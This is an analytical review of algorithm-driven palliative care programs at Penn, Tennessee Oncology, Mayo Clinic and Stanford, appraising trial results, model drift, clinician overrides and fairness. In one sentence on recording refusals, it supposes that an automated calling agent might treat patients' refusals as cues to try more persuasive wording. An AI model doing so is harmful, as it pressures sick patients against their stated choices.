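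Of the 1,166 people who responded to the patient survey, 88% wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, and 62% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. The questionnaire was short, and people may change their minds after hearing what "everything" involves. Still, their answers are a reason not to take a drop in aggressive treatment as proof that patients got what they wanted.

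### Chemotherapy near death, and what stayed the same

In 2023, Manz and colleagues reported on the care of 1,188 patients who had died, with hospice data for 856 of them. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was, after adjustment, less likely with the prompts.

| Outcome | Usual care | Prompts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
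| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70–4.24) |
| Enrollment in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78–2.59) |

The average stay in hospice also hardly changed, at 24 days under usual care and 26 with the prompts. Because the intervals are wide, the trial cannot rule out an effect on hospice or intensive care. In the university's news story, Meagan Raeke reported the fall in chemotherapy prominently but also listed the outcomes that had not changed.

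The chemotherapy result is weaker than it looks. Only 24 patients in the usual-care group had treatment in their last two weeks. A simple test on the raw counts gives a P value of about 0.15, so chance could explain the difference. The raw odds ratio is 0.70, and adjusting for clinic and period lowers it to 0.25. Manz and colleagues also report adjusted odds ratios of 0.37 for flagged patients and 0.84 for unflagged ones. The overall estimate of 0.25 is lower than both, which can happen in an adjusted analysis but suggests that the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

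Treatment near death fell less among the flagged patients, whom the text messages were about (from 8.3% to 7.2%), than among the unflagged (from 12.9% to 6.3%). One would expect the opposite if conversations prompted by the texts had caused the decline. The follow-up also ran until April 20, 2020, so it included the first weeks of the pandemic, when no clinic remained on usual care for comparison.

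The second trial found no significant difference between its groups in palliative care referrals or aggressive care near death. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the doctors of all patients in the second trial were already getting reminders, but it doesn't support that result either. The safest reading of the two trials is that the prompts produced many more recorded conversations and may have reduced late chemotherapy.

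Even with the prompts, most patients who died had no conversation on record. The share who had one rose from 19.5% under usual care to 31.4%.

### What the pandemic did to the model

The model's inputs come from ordinary care, which the pandemic disrupted in spring 2020. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tracked the model's scores across 237,336 cancer visits in 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the model flagged 59% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42%. Death rates were similar in the two periods, but the share of visits scored above the 10% threshold fell from 35% to 28%.

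Missing blood tests were part of the reason. The share of visits with no laboratory results from the preceding months rose from 18% to 24%. When Parikh and colleagues built the model, they filled in missing test values with the median of all patients' results and missing counts with zero. A very sick patient who stayed home and skipped her blood tests could therefore look to the model like someone with ordinary albumin and little need for testing. In late 2020, the average predicted risk was 1.5% at visits without recent tests and 14% at visits with them.

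Those averages exaggerate the problem, because healthier patients need fewer tests in any year. The average predicted risk fell from 13.2% to 11.0% by late 2020. By a rough estimate from these averages, it would have fallen only to about 11.8% if the share of visits without tests had stayed at 18%, so the extra untested visits account for a little over a third of the drop. Video and telephone appointments, which rose from almost none to 26% of visits, may have contributed, as may less frequent testing of patients who still had some results on file.

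Common summary statistics would have shown little sign of the problem. The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Doctors were also unlikely to notice the problem, because a missed patient only makes the list shorter. Scores began to return to normal toward the end of 2020, presumably as patients came back for routine care.

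Drift led the Penn model to miss more deaths, but it can also cause more false alarms. Parikh later worked on *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), a study of a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally. The study compared slow change before the pandemic with the sudden change after it began. Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network in an interview that the score's positive predictive value had fallen by 4% over five years, adding about 18,000 false positives by 2021. A hospital therefore has to track both kinds of error at the threshold it uses.

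### The reminders become routine

Penn kept the system and, according to Penn Medicine's *Nudges to Increase Serious Illness Conversations*, has put it in place across all its oncology practices. The second trial left out clinicians who treated only leukemia or bone marrow transplant patients, partly because the model performs poorly for those patients.

More than 80% of the high-risk patients in that trial had no recorded conversation, and Takvorian and colleagues suspect that reminders alone can't raise the rate further. They suggest adding more labor-intensive help, such as trained lay health workers. Manz and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that every text-message prompt went to an oncologist with little time, and they proposed that future systems involve other staff or refer patients to palliative care specialists.

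## Automatic palliative referrals and who overrides them: the Tennessee Oncology trial

In Pennsylvania, nothing changed if an oncologist ignored the text message. At Tennessee Oncology, a network of community clinics that treats an estimated 37% of the state's cancer patients, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a palliative care appointment if the oncologist did nothing. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this randomized trial, BE-a-PAL, which ran at 15 clinics from November 2022 to December 2023 and covered 562 patients with stage III or IV lung cancer or non-colorectal gastrointestinal cancer.

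### A points score instead of a trained model

The software that picked the patients was not a mortality prediction model. Nobody had trained it on past deaths, and it did not estimate anyone's chance of dying. It added up points under rules that the researchers and the practice's staff had adapted from national palliative care guidelines:

- One point each for bone metastases, other distant metastases, spinal cord compression, chronic lung disease, heart failure, kidney disease and dementia.
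- One point each for poor physical functioning and for high scores on distress and depression questionnaires.
- One point for being under 40 or over 70.
- Two points for every emergency visit or hospital stay in the previous 12 weeks.

Patients with stage III cancer needed two points to qualify, and patients with stage IV cancer needed one. A cancer usually counts as stage IV because it has spread to distant organs, which earned a point, so most stage IV patients probably qualified on that alone.

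Parikh and colleagues explain in the trial's supplement how the practice chose these rules. It left out spiritual concerns, delirium and patients' understanding of their prognosis because the software could not easily extract them from the record. It also dropped the pain score, which staff considered unreliable. Hospital use counted double partly because the practice's leaders had made "value-based cancer care" a priority. Like a predicted risk of death, the score is therefore only a rough proxy for how much a patient would gain from palliative care. Within 24 weeks, 32% of the patients had died, close to the 35% of flagged patients who died in the Pennsylvania trial, although the choice of cancers probably explains most of the Tennessee death rate.

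The trial is still relevant to automation because it tested what happens after a patient is flagged. Referrals went ahead without a doctor's approval, and that step works the same way whether a rule or a neural network picks the patient. Rules also make oversight easier, because a doctor can check whether a patient has lung disease and is over 70, but has much less to check when given a predicted risk of 34%.

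### Forty-eight hours to object

Every Sunday, the software scored patients with appointments in the coming week. A research staff member then checked their charts and removed anyone who had died, entered hospice, already booked a palliative care visit or been scored incorrectly.

At seven randomly chosen clinics, the patient's clinician then received a message listing the reasons the patient qualified. Clinicians who agreed with the referral had "no need to reply", but to stop it they had to reply within 48 hours and were asked for a reason. Behavioral researchers call asking for a reason in this way accountable justification. If the clinician didn't stop the referral, a nurse phoned the patient, used a script to describe palliative care as extra support alongside cancer treatment, and offered an appointment, which the patient could decline.

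At the other eight clinics, doctors referred patients as they saw fit. For two years, doctors in both groups had been receiving reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues', so the trial tested what the flag, the default and the nurse's call together added to those reports.

| Outcome | Usual care | Default referral |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks | 22 of 266 (8.3%) | 130 of 296 (43.9%) |
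| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 14 of 87 (16.1%) | 6 of 92 (6.5%) |
| Entered hospice less than 3 days before death | 12 of 87 (13.8%) | 9 of 92 (9.8%) |
| Average change in quality of life at 24 weeks (scale of 0 to 56) | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Average change in feeling heard and understood at 24 weeks (scale of 0 to 4) | 0 | −0.1 |

The increase in visits is far too large to be due to chance. The adjusted odds of a visit were 8.9 times as high as under usual care. The increase was at least as large among patients not recorded as non-Hispanic white, from 3.9% to 53.0%, though that group included people of unknown ethnicity.

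The fall in late cancer treatment is much less certain. It is based on 20 patients, and a simple test on the raw counts gives a P value of about 0.04. If two more patients in the default group had received treatment in their last two weeks, the P value would have been about 0.13. The Pennsylvania result was in the same direction but was also fragile.

The quality-of-life comparison is close to uninterpretable. The researchers surveyed only patients who had completed a palliative care visit in the default group, but a random selection of patients in the control group. The comparison was therefore no longer randomized, and people who accept palliative care may well have worse symptoms than people picked at random. Only 38 patients in one group and 40 in the other answered at 24 weeks.

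In an interview for The ASCO Post's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into Electronic Health Records Is Increasing*, Parikh attributed the lack of improvement to measurement problems and low response rates, because tightly controlled trials had already found that early palliative care improves quality of life. His explanation is reasonable, but patients in this trial who had any palliative care typically had about three visits, compared with up to six in some earlier trials, so they may also have had too little care to feel much better. The trial shows that default referrals get patients to a palliative care clinic, but it doesn't show that patients benefited from going.

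### Who stopped the referrals

The software proposed 296 referrals at the default clinics. Clinicians stopped 31 of them (10.5%) and let 265 (89.5%) through. Of those 265 patients, 166 (62.6%) agreed to a visit and 99 did not, so patients turned down about three times as many referrals as clinicians did. By the end of 12 weeks, 130 patients had completed a visit.

Some of the 99 may never have given a clear answer. *BE-a-PAL*, an earlier conference abstract by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, reported that 79% of patients agreed. That would fit 166 acceptances among about 210 patients, so perhaps the nurse never reached the rest. Even then, about 21% of the patients who answered would have refused, twice the doctors' rate.

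Doctors most often objected that the patient was doing too well, as they did in 12 of the 33 comments in the supplement. They described practical or personal obstacles in seven comments, thought it was too early in another seven, and wanted to talk to the patient first in five. In the other two, the patient was already getting palliative care elsewhere.

Several of these comments contained facts that the score could not use. Six described patients who were in remission or whose doctors had treated them in the hope of a cure. One woman had taken an immunotherapy drug for seven years with no sign of disease. The rules could only add points, so her good health could not lower her score.

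Other comments were guesses about what the patient would want or could manage. One doctor didn't think the patient "would want this service". Another noted that the patient spoke no English but his son-in-law did, and another that the patient was blind and relied on her son for transport. The doctors may have been right, but these patients didn't get to answer for themselves.

The opted-out patients had the same median score as the other patients, 2, and a similar share had stage IV cancer (68%, compared with 70%). Only 31 patients were opted out, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the figures suggest that the doctors were relying on information outside the score, so raising the threshold would not have replaced their judgment.

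The supplement gives reasons for only six of the patients who declined. Two felt they had no symptoms or had them under control, and a third already saw a pain specialist. One was overwhelmed by appointments. Another depended on relatives for lifts and disliked phone and video visits. The sixth had not heard about the referral from the oncologist and wanted to discuss it first. Five of the doctors who opted out had also wanted that discussion first. The practice was right not to demand explanations from sick people, but as a result much more is known about the doctors' 31 objections than about the 99 patients who did not accept.

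### A similar default in eleven hospitals

An earlier, much larger trial used the same kind of default for hospital patients who qualified because of illnesses other than cancer. Courtright, Madden and colleagues studied patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 US hospitals between 2016 and 2018 (*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, 2024). Fixed rules selected these patients too. For example, patients with chronic lung disease qualified if they needed oxygen or had had two hospital stays in the past year.

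The hospitals started the default at different, randomly assigned times. At 2 p.m. on a patient's second day, the software created an order for a palliative care consultation and alerted the doctor in charge, who had 24 hours to cancel it. Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours, consultation rates were 43.9% with the default (by coincidence, the same as in Tennessee) and 16.6% under usual care. Consultations also came about a day earlier with the default.

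Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change. More patients left the hospital with do-not-resuscitate orders or went to hospice, while deaths in hospital were similar. Scott Halpern, one of the trial's leaders, said on the GeriPal podcast that this pattern suggests care matched patients' goals but does not prove it.

A further analysis found that stays were nearly 10% shorter for the estimated 27% of patients who would have seen a palliative specialist only because of the default. The analysis assumes that the default affected length of stay only through the consultation. That assumption could fail if, for example, the alert led some doctors to discuss the patient's wishes themselves.

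Doctors canceled 9.6% of the orders, and in 53.1% of those cases the reason was that the patient had no palliative care needs at the time, according to Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024). But about 45% of patients never saw the palliative team even though their orders weren't canceled. Some left the hospital or died first. The teams chose which of the others to see, and most had little or no lasting extra staff. The researchers had planned to include patients from the age of 45, but raised the minimum to 65 after the number of consultations in a pilot year alarmed the palliative teams.

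In both trials, most of the filtering of referrals happened after doctors had the chance to object. Much of it was done by patients in Tennessee and by busy consultation teams in the hospitals. When doctors rarely override a default, someone else has to decide which referrals are worth pursuing, and that person may know the patient less well.

### Agreement, inertia or deference

The researchers have read the low override rates as a good sign. Courtright described the hospital default as "generally acceptable to clinicians" in Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care*. The National Institute on Aging, which funded that trial, drew a similar conclusion in *Can palliative care consults in hospitals improve end of life care* (2024). Parikh called oncologists and patients "remarkably amenable" to automatic referral in Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach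 improves access to palliative care*. That description is too strong for the patients, since more than a third did not accept.

A doctor who lets a referral stand may have read the message and agreed with it. But the doctor may not have opened it, or may have meant to reply and forgotten. Or the doctor may have had doubts and deferred to the software, the guidelines or the management. The override rate can't distinguish these possibilities. Here are three invented clinics, each with 300 automatic referrals and 30 opt-outs:

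| What explains most of the silence | Unsuitable referrals | Messages read | Opt-outs | Unsuitable referrals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30 | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Inertia | 60 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Deference | 120 | 300 | 30 | 90 |

Doctors at the inertia clinic read half their messages and stop every unsuitable referral they read about. Doctors at the deference clinic read every message but object to only a quarter of the unsuitable referrals. All three clinics could report the same 10% override rate.

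There is good evidence that inertia matters. About 17% of patients had a palliative care consultation when hospital doctors had to order it themselves, but once consultations were ordered automatically unless doctors canceled them, doctors let about 90% of the orders stand. Halpern said canceling an order was no harder than placing one normally is. The patients met the same criteria in both periods, so it makes little sense to read doctors' inaction as a judgment against palliative care in the first period and for it in the second.

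The alert also drew doctors' attention to the patient, which may explain some of the change. But attention doesn't always have much effect. In *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care*, a before-and-after study of 380 patients at one center, oncologists filled in a digital referral tool at every visit. They referred 21% of patients within 24 weeks, compared with 20% before they had the tool. If the oncologist did nothing, no nurse phoned the patient.

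Doctors also seem to reject more flags when they have to judge each one. In the 2018 Pennsylvania pilot, clinicians judged 42% of flagged patients unsuitable for a conversation in the coming week. They were answering a different question about different patients, so the contrast with Tennessee's 10.5% is only suggestive.

There is also reasonable evidence that the doctors agreed with the referrals. National guidelines recommend early palliative care for patients like those in Tennessee, and the research staff had already removed the obvious mistakes. *Community Oncologists have a Favorable View of Algorithm-Based Default Palliative Care Referrals* (2024) reports interviews with 12 clinicians from the default clinics. They generally found the criteria appropriate and the message a useful reminder, though some found the age rules confusing. They may have been polite because their employer runs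 the program, but their praise is consistent with what the doctors did.

Doctors may also accept a default out of both agreement and inertia. A busy oncologist may favor palliative care for nearly every patient with advanced cancer but rarely get around to arranging it, so an automatic referral is convenient. The likeliest explanation for the Tennessee result is that most doctors approved of the program in general and did not look closely at each referral. Such light review would be fairly harmless when the action is only the offer of an appointment, but it would be poor protection against a more serious mistake.

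Deference is harder to detect. The message in Tennessee ended with the names of the practice's chief medical officer and its president, so a doctor who opted out was giving senior managers a reason for departing from their policy. This could lower the override rate even if the referrals were no better. But one doctor explained an opt-out only with "no", which does not suggest much worry about how management would react.

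Interviews at Mount Sinai in New York show why deference might appeal to doctors. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses, nurse practitioners and social workers. ALERT is a trained model that predicts whether patients with advanced cancer will die within six months. The hospital had not yet put it into use.

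The clinicians warned against relying too heavily on the algorithm. One oncologist wanted to see its accuracy before "modifying any decisions based on that", and a nurse practitioner expected to combine its prediction with her own judgment. Others feared that predictions would distress patients or fail to keep up with new treatments.

Yet some interviewees also hoped the number would settle difficult arguments. A gastrointestinal oncologist wanted machine-based data "to talk about why not offering chemotherapy is reasonable". A social worker thought it might temper the optimism of oncologists who had become attached to their patients. These are sensible uses for a good prediction, but a doctor who wants an objective reason to stop treatment also has a motive not to question the score. That could lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The interviews cannot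 show how common this would be, because people's intentions before a system arrives are a poor guide to what they do in a busy clinic.

Better data could separate the three explanations:

- Records of which messages doctors opened, and for how long, would expose simple inattention.
- Independent clinicians could review a random sample of the referrals that went ahead. If they found few unsuitable ones, agreement would become much more plausible.
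- Researchers could insert some deliberately wrong referrals, for example for patients in remission, and intercept them before a nurse called. Doctors who opened these messages and still let the referrals through would be deferring or skimming.
- A trial could randomly assign some doctors to a default and require others to answer yes or no for the same kind of patient.

Some of this work has begun. The University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center, which studies palliative care, is running a trial with the MedStar Health hospitals that compares an alert alone with an alert plus a default order. The center expects the first results in 2027 or 2028. Another of its trials, at six Penn hospitals, uses a predicted risk of death to trigger an alert and requires doctors to make an active choice about palliative care, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah. Both trials should show how much difference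 it makes to treat a doctor's silence as consent, though neither directly measures whether doctors examine the cases they approve.

### What a patient's refusal adds

Patients in Tennessee had to agree to a referral explicitly. A nurse explained palliative care, answered questions and asked whether they wanted an appointment. A patient who refused had at least heard the offer, whereas a doctor who stayed silent may not have read the message about the referral. A doctor's silence is no evidence of whether a referral is suitable if the doctor would have stayed silent either way.

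The patient also knows things that her doctor may not, and that may be missing from the software's data, such as how tired she is of appointments or whether her daughter can take another morning off work. The burden of the visit falls on her, and whether the referral is right depends partly on what she wants. Doctors had let all 265 referrals through, but about 99 of those patients did not take up the offer, so a doctor's lack of objection was a poor guide to whether a patient wanted palliative care.

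Nobody knows whether the doctors' objections were a better guide, because the nurse did not call the 31 opted-out patients. If she had called them and about 63% had accepted, the objections would not have predicted what patients wanted, though some could still have been medically sound.

A patient who refuses palliative care may still need it, though. The patient who relied on relatives for lifts was turning down another trip, and the one who wanted to ask the oncologist first might later have accepted. Patients' answers also depend on how palliative care is described to them. Parikh credits part of the trial's success to the nurse describing it as support during treatment, whereas many oncologists describe it as end-of-life care. Agreeing on the phone did not always lead to a visit either, as 36 of the 166 patients who agreed had not completed one 12 weeks later.

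A hospital should therefore record a refusal as "not this appointment, for now", with the reason if the patient offers one. If software recorded it as "no palliative care needs", a patient who refused because of a scheduling problem would have a false entry in their medical record. An agent that made the calls itself could also wrongly treat each refusal as a reason to try more persuasive wording.

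Researchers in Toronto are now collecting the explanations that are mostly missing from the Tennessee trial. *A New Horizon* (Dent, Sue-A-Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to interview about 40 cancer patients, half of whom will have declined early palliative care when a nurse offered it after a symptom questionnaire.

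## Predicting referrals instead of deaths: the Mayo Clinic tool

Researchers at Mayo Clinic tried to predict the need for palliative care more directly than the Pennsylvania model, which picked patients by their risk of dying, or Tennessee Oncology's software, which added up points. They trained their models on whether doctors had called in the palliative care team for past patients.

*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) calls death a "substandard" proxy for the need for palliative care. A model trained to predict referrals could give a high score to a woman in severe pain with years to live, if Mayo's doctors had usually referred patients like her.

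### What the two models learned

Mayo built one model for hospital patients and another for primary care. *Improving the delivery of palliative care through predictive modeling and healthcare informatics* (Murphree, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes training the hospital model on 68,349 hospital stays from 2017. The paper says the model predicts "the need for" a palliative consultation, but health records have no entry for need, so the label was almost certainly whether a consultation took place.

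The model's strongest inputs fit that reading. They were previous palliative care, the hospital unit, albumin, troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and metastatic cancer. The first two reflect how doctors refer patients as much as how ill the patients are.

The primary care model's label is clearer. Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, trained the model on 116,108 adults, who had 571 palliative consultations in 15 months, or about one for every 200 patients. Its inputs included pain scores and opioid use, which the Pennsylvania model lacked, along with diagnoses, laboratory results and past hospital stays.

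The model treated death and entry into hospice as censoring events rather than outcomes, so a patient's data stopped at either one. A man who spent his last three months in pain and died without a referral therefore counted as three months without a consultation. Records like his lowered the model's predicted chance that similar patients would see the palliative team.

Both models performed very well by the usual measure. The hospital model had an AUC of 0.90 in testing and 0.91 in use, and the primary care model scored 0.96 on the equivalent measure for events over time. These scores measure how well the models reproduce past referrals, so if doctors overlooked some kinds of patient, a model that also overlooks them scores higher.

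### Copying past neglect

Suppose 100 patients with cancer and 100 with heart failure are suffering equally and are equally likely to die within a year, but doctors have called in the palliative team for 40% of such cancer patients and 10% of such heart failure patients in the past. A perfectly calibrated model of death would give both groups the same average score, while one of referrals would give them averages of 40% and 10%. A list of the dozen highest referral scores would therefore probably contain mostly cancer patients.

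Heinzen and colleagues acknowledge that past consultations may be skewed toward some populations. They reply that patients the model serves badly will still get the usual care, while those it serves well will have their needs met sooner. That holds only if there are enough palliative specialists to see everyone who needs one. When appointments are scarce, a flagged patient can take one that an unflagged patient would have had. Even with unlimited appointments, the gap between patients the model serves well and those it serves badly would grow. Their reply also doesn't address whether the model is less accurate for some groups, which researchers at Stanford have measured for other models.

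A referral model is therefore most useful for finding patients whom doctors would normally refer but have missed or not yet referred, and much less useful for finding the kinds of patient doctors seldom refer. A death label has less of this problem, because the recorded date of death doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed the patient's pain.

### A specialist reads the list first

In Tennessee, a referral went ahead unless the oncologist objected. At Mayo, two clinicians had to agree before anyone offered the patient a consultation.

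Mayo named the hospital system Control Tower. On weekdays, an operator watched a screen that ranked inpatients by a score from 0 to 100. Once a day, the operator removed unsuitable names, such as patients about to go home, and emailed the palliative care team the 12 highest-ranked remaining patients, with the main factors behind each score. A team member reviewed each patient and recorded whether he or she agreed. If so, and if the patient's unit had started using the tool, the team suggested that the doctors in charge make a referral.

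The list had 12 names because that matched the palliative team's expected capacity. The cutoff in the ranking therefore depended more on staffing than on weighing missed patients against needless reviews.

Mayo Clinic's *AI and your medical air traffic controller* describes how the team settled on this arrangement. Brian Pickering, the anesthesiologist who thought of the system, wanted "a human filter" between the algorithm and the patients. He worried about how patients would feel if an algorithm suddenly singled them out as people who should think about their goals of care. The original plan was for a general medical expert to screen many kinds of alerts, but during testing the team found that a palliative care specialist needed to read this tool's alerts.

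In primary care, two palliative specialists reviewed the 40 highest-scoring patients each week. They could accept a patient, postpone the case briefly, or set it aside for 90 days. If they accepted someone whose clinic was using the tool, they messaged the patient's primary care doctor, who decided whether to order a consultation. Heinzen and colleagues expected this review to spare doctors many false alarms, and thought doctors would welcome a request from a colleague more than one from unfamiliar software.

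A specialist who has read the chart and says yes gives much better evidence that a referral is suitable than an oncologist who doesn't reply to a message.

### The hospital trial

Twelve nursing units at two Mayo hospitals in Rochester switched to the tool in stages, in random order, between August 2019 and November 2020. Wilson, Ramar and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023). Patients in the tool group had palliative consultations at 1.44 times the rate of patients under usual care (95% interval 1.11 to 1.92).

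The increase is clear but far smaller than those from the Tennessee and eleven-hospital defaults. The comparison is loose because the patients and starting rates differed, but a system that requires two people to approve a consultation would likely produce fewer consultations than one that proceeds unless someone objects.

The analysis included only 1,717 of the 2,544 randomized patients (67%). Some of the loss may be harmless. The plan gave staff two weeks to settle in at the start of each 75-day stage, and dropping the patients from those weeks would remove about a fifth of the total, but not a third. If patients left the analysis for different reasons in the two groups, the remaining groups might no longer be comparable.

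A deeper problem is that the trial's main outcome, a palliative care consultation, was also the event the model was trained to predict. The model identified patients likely to have a consultation, the palliative team suggested consultations for them, and the researchers counted how many took place. The tool could have passed this test even if the consultations did not help patients.

Readmission to hospital is a more independent measure. The odds ratio was 0.75 (0.57 to 0.97) for readmission within 60 days and 0.72 (0.55 to 0.93) within 90 days. Wilson and colleagues rightly call this evidence exploratory. Their published plan named readmission within 30 days as an outcome, but the trial's abstract gives figures only for 60 and 90 days. The plan also counted only readmissions to Mayo's own facilities.

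Fewer readmissions could mean that patients had better control of their pain at home. But patients who have died can't be readmitted, and those in hospice seldom are, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients in each group died or entered hospice. Some patients also want to go back to the hospital, and for them a readmission may not be a bad outcome.

The choice of units is another reason for caution. Mayo chose the 12 units, which covered cardiology, critical care and oncology, partly because they already worked with the palliative team. Doctors elsewhere may be less willing to accept a suggestion from specialists they hardly know.

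### Weaker results in primary care

Mayo's primary care trial ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and its results appeared in 2026. The software scored 118,049 patients and presented 934 of them to the specialists, some more than once. The specialists accepted 273 of 1,512 cases, a positive predictive value of 18%.

This can happen even with a model that scores 0.96, because so few primary care patients see a palliative specialist that a small error rate among the rest produces many false flags. Specialists also set patients aside because their symptoms were already under control or because they had recently discussed their goals of care, so not every rejection was a mistake by the model.

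The specialists messaged primary care doctors about 142 patients. The doctors ordered consultations for 72 of them, and 37 had completed one by the end of the pilot.

It took 60.9 days with the tool for 0.1% of the patient population to have a consultation, compared with 71.8 days without it, so the consultation rate was about 18% higher with the tool. The researchers estimated an 88% probability of any true improvement, which is below the usual standard. The effect on orders was more convincing. Doctors ordered consultations for 0.1% of patients in 42.8 days instead of 63.9, a rate about 49% higher. That is close to the 44% increase in the hospital trial, but in primary care much of the increase in orders did not lead to more consultations.

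The trial was also too small to be conclusive. Heinzen and colleagues designed it to detect a doubling of the consultation rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It took place during the pandemic, when patients had good reasons to put off appointments.

Only 28 of the 92 doctors who received messages answered a survey about them. Three-quarters of those 28 found the messages at least moderately helpful. When no referral followed, the most common reason, given by 10 doctors, was that the patient wasn't interested. Only two said they had disagreed with the recommendation. One doctor reported that some patients and families accepted a referral more easily when told that an algorithm had identified the need. That may have helped those patients, but it also suggests that patients, like doctors, may defer to software, in this case to a prediction of what doctors usually do.

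In a later pilot in an intensive care unit at Mayo's Florida hospital, most of the flagged patients were also dropped after the specialist's review. Between August 2024 and January 2025, an updated version of the hospital model flagged 52 patients. A palliative specialist judged 46 of them suitable for a consultation, but the intensive care doctors agreed to only 17. They gave no reason for declining 16 of the other 29. Some of the intensive care doctors were already having palliative care conversations themselves, which the score could not account for.

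### The version announced with Bayesian Health

On May 19, 2026, Mayo Clinic announced a new version of the tool, developed with Bayesian Health, a company whose software monitors patients' records for signs that they need attention. Palliative care teams can use it to see which patients across the hospital might benefit from a consultation. Bedside clinicians also get guidance from the software, whereas in the trial they heard about flagged patients from a palliative care colleague. If some of the trial's effect came from the colleague's personal request, a hospital that relies on the software's guidance alone may see a smaller effect.

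The announcement cites the hospital trial of the earlier version as evidence.

| Claim in the announcement | Published trial and plan |
|---|---|
| 44% increase in timely palliative care referrals | Consultation rate 1.44 times that of usual care (1.11–1.92) |
| 25% reduction in 60-day readmissions | Odds ratio 0.75 (0.57–0.97), exploratory |
| 28% reduction in 90-day readmissions | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.55–0.93), exploratory |
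| Improved patient quality of life | Not a planned outcome, and not in the abstract |

The first claim is a fair summary. The readmission claims omit the word "exploratory" and present odds ratios as risk ratios. If 30% of usual-care patients had returned within 60 days, an odds ratio of 0.75 would lower that to about 24%, a relative reduction of 19% rather than 25%.

The quality-of-life claim is the most doubtful of the four. Wilson and colleagues planned to take all their outcomes from medical and billing records, collecting nothing extra from patients. They wrote in 2021 that quality of life seemed a more important measure, but that they had chosen one they could collect routinely without much burden on the practice. The trial was therefore not designed to show whether the new tool improves quality of life, though it may well do so.

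Mayo says in the announcement that it has a financial interest in the technology and will use any revenue for its nonprofit work. Patrick Wilson, the first author of the hospital trial, has disclosed that he is a named inventor on a patent covering the algorithm and receives royalties from its licensing. Both interests are good reasons to rely on the published paper over the announcement, though neither makes the trial's figures wrong.

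According to the announcement, the software "continuously learns from clinician feedback and local patient populations", but it gives no details of what counts as feedback. If specialists' decisions to accept or reject a flag become the new label, the label could improve, because a specialist who has just read the chart is probably a better judge of need than the doctor who did or didn't make a referral years ago.

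But specialists give this feedback only about patients the software flags. If it never flags people with advanced lung disease, the feedback won't show that they needed help. Mayo could reduce this problem by having specialists also review a random sample of patients with low scores.

Specialists' rejections are also ambiguous, like the patients' refusals in Tennessee. A specialist may reject a flag because the patient is comfortable or because the team is full that day. If the software treated both kinds of rejection alike, those from a short-staffed month could make it underestimate how much care patients need.

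Learning also changes the tool, so the trial evidence may not apply to later versions. Mayo had already updated the hospital model using admissions from January 2020 to September 2023. That period includes much of the trial, so the tool had prompted some of the consultations in its new data. A hospital using software that keeps learning would have to keep testing it, preferably by measuring something other than the number of consultations.

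Mayo may be starting to measure whether its tool helps patients. *How Mayo Clinic Adopted an Innovative AI Tool for Palliative Care Utilization*, from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, reports that Mayo now monitors patients' symptom burden along with consultation orders, length of stay and readmissions. Of these measures, symptom burden is closest to what palliative care aims to improve. If Mayo compares symptom burden between similar patients with and without the tool, it could find out whether the model picks patients whom a consultation helps.

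## Who the models miss: the Stanford fairness audit

Stanford's hospitals and clinics also use mortality models to choose patients for conversations. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, checked the accuracy of two of these models, overall and by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The audit was small and used doctors' opinions in place of actual deaths, but it found a group of patients whom one model hardly ever flagged.

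### A program that began with hospital deaths

In 2017, Stanford's leaders noticed that more patients were dying in its hospitals than expected. They thought a major cause was that few seriously ill patients, especially those with cancer, had a recorded conversation about their goals, according to Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023), a case study written for an industry award. A hospital's death count falls when patients die at home instead, even if no one lives longer, but many people would prefer to die at home. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Californians wanted to, while only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened there.

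Stanford trained 800 clinicians to hold serious illness conversations. In July 2020, its general medicine wards began using a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of dying within 12 months and updates the estimate daily. The software marks patients above 25% as "Recommended for Advance Care Planning" in a column that every clinician can see. By January 2022, it had flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays (22%). In an earlier test on past patients, about 60% of those it flagged died within a year.

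The cancer clinics used a different model and added lay care coaches, who are trained staff but not clinicians. Coaches began talking with patients in 2019, but oncologists had set narrow criteria for choosing patients, and the coaches spent a lot of time searching records for people who qualified. From June 2020, two clinics received a weekly email with the model's survival predictions for patients with metastatic cancer. Coaches contacted those predicted to live two years or less and discussed everything in the conversation guide except prognosis, which they left to the oncologist. Stanford told the oncologists not to use the predictions to make treatment decisions.

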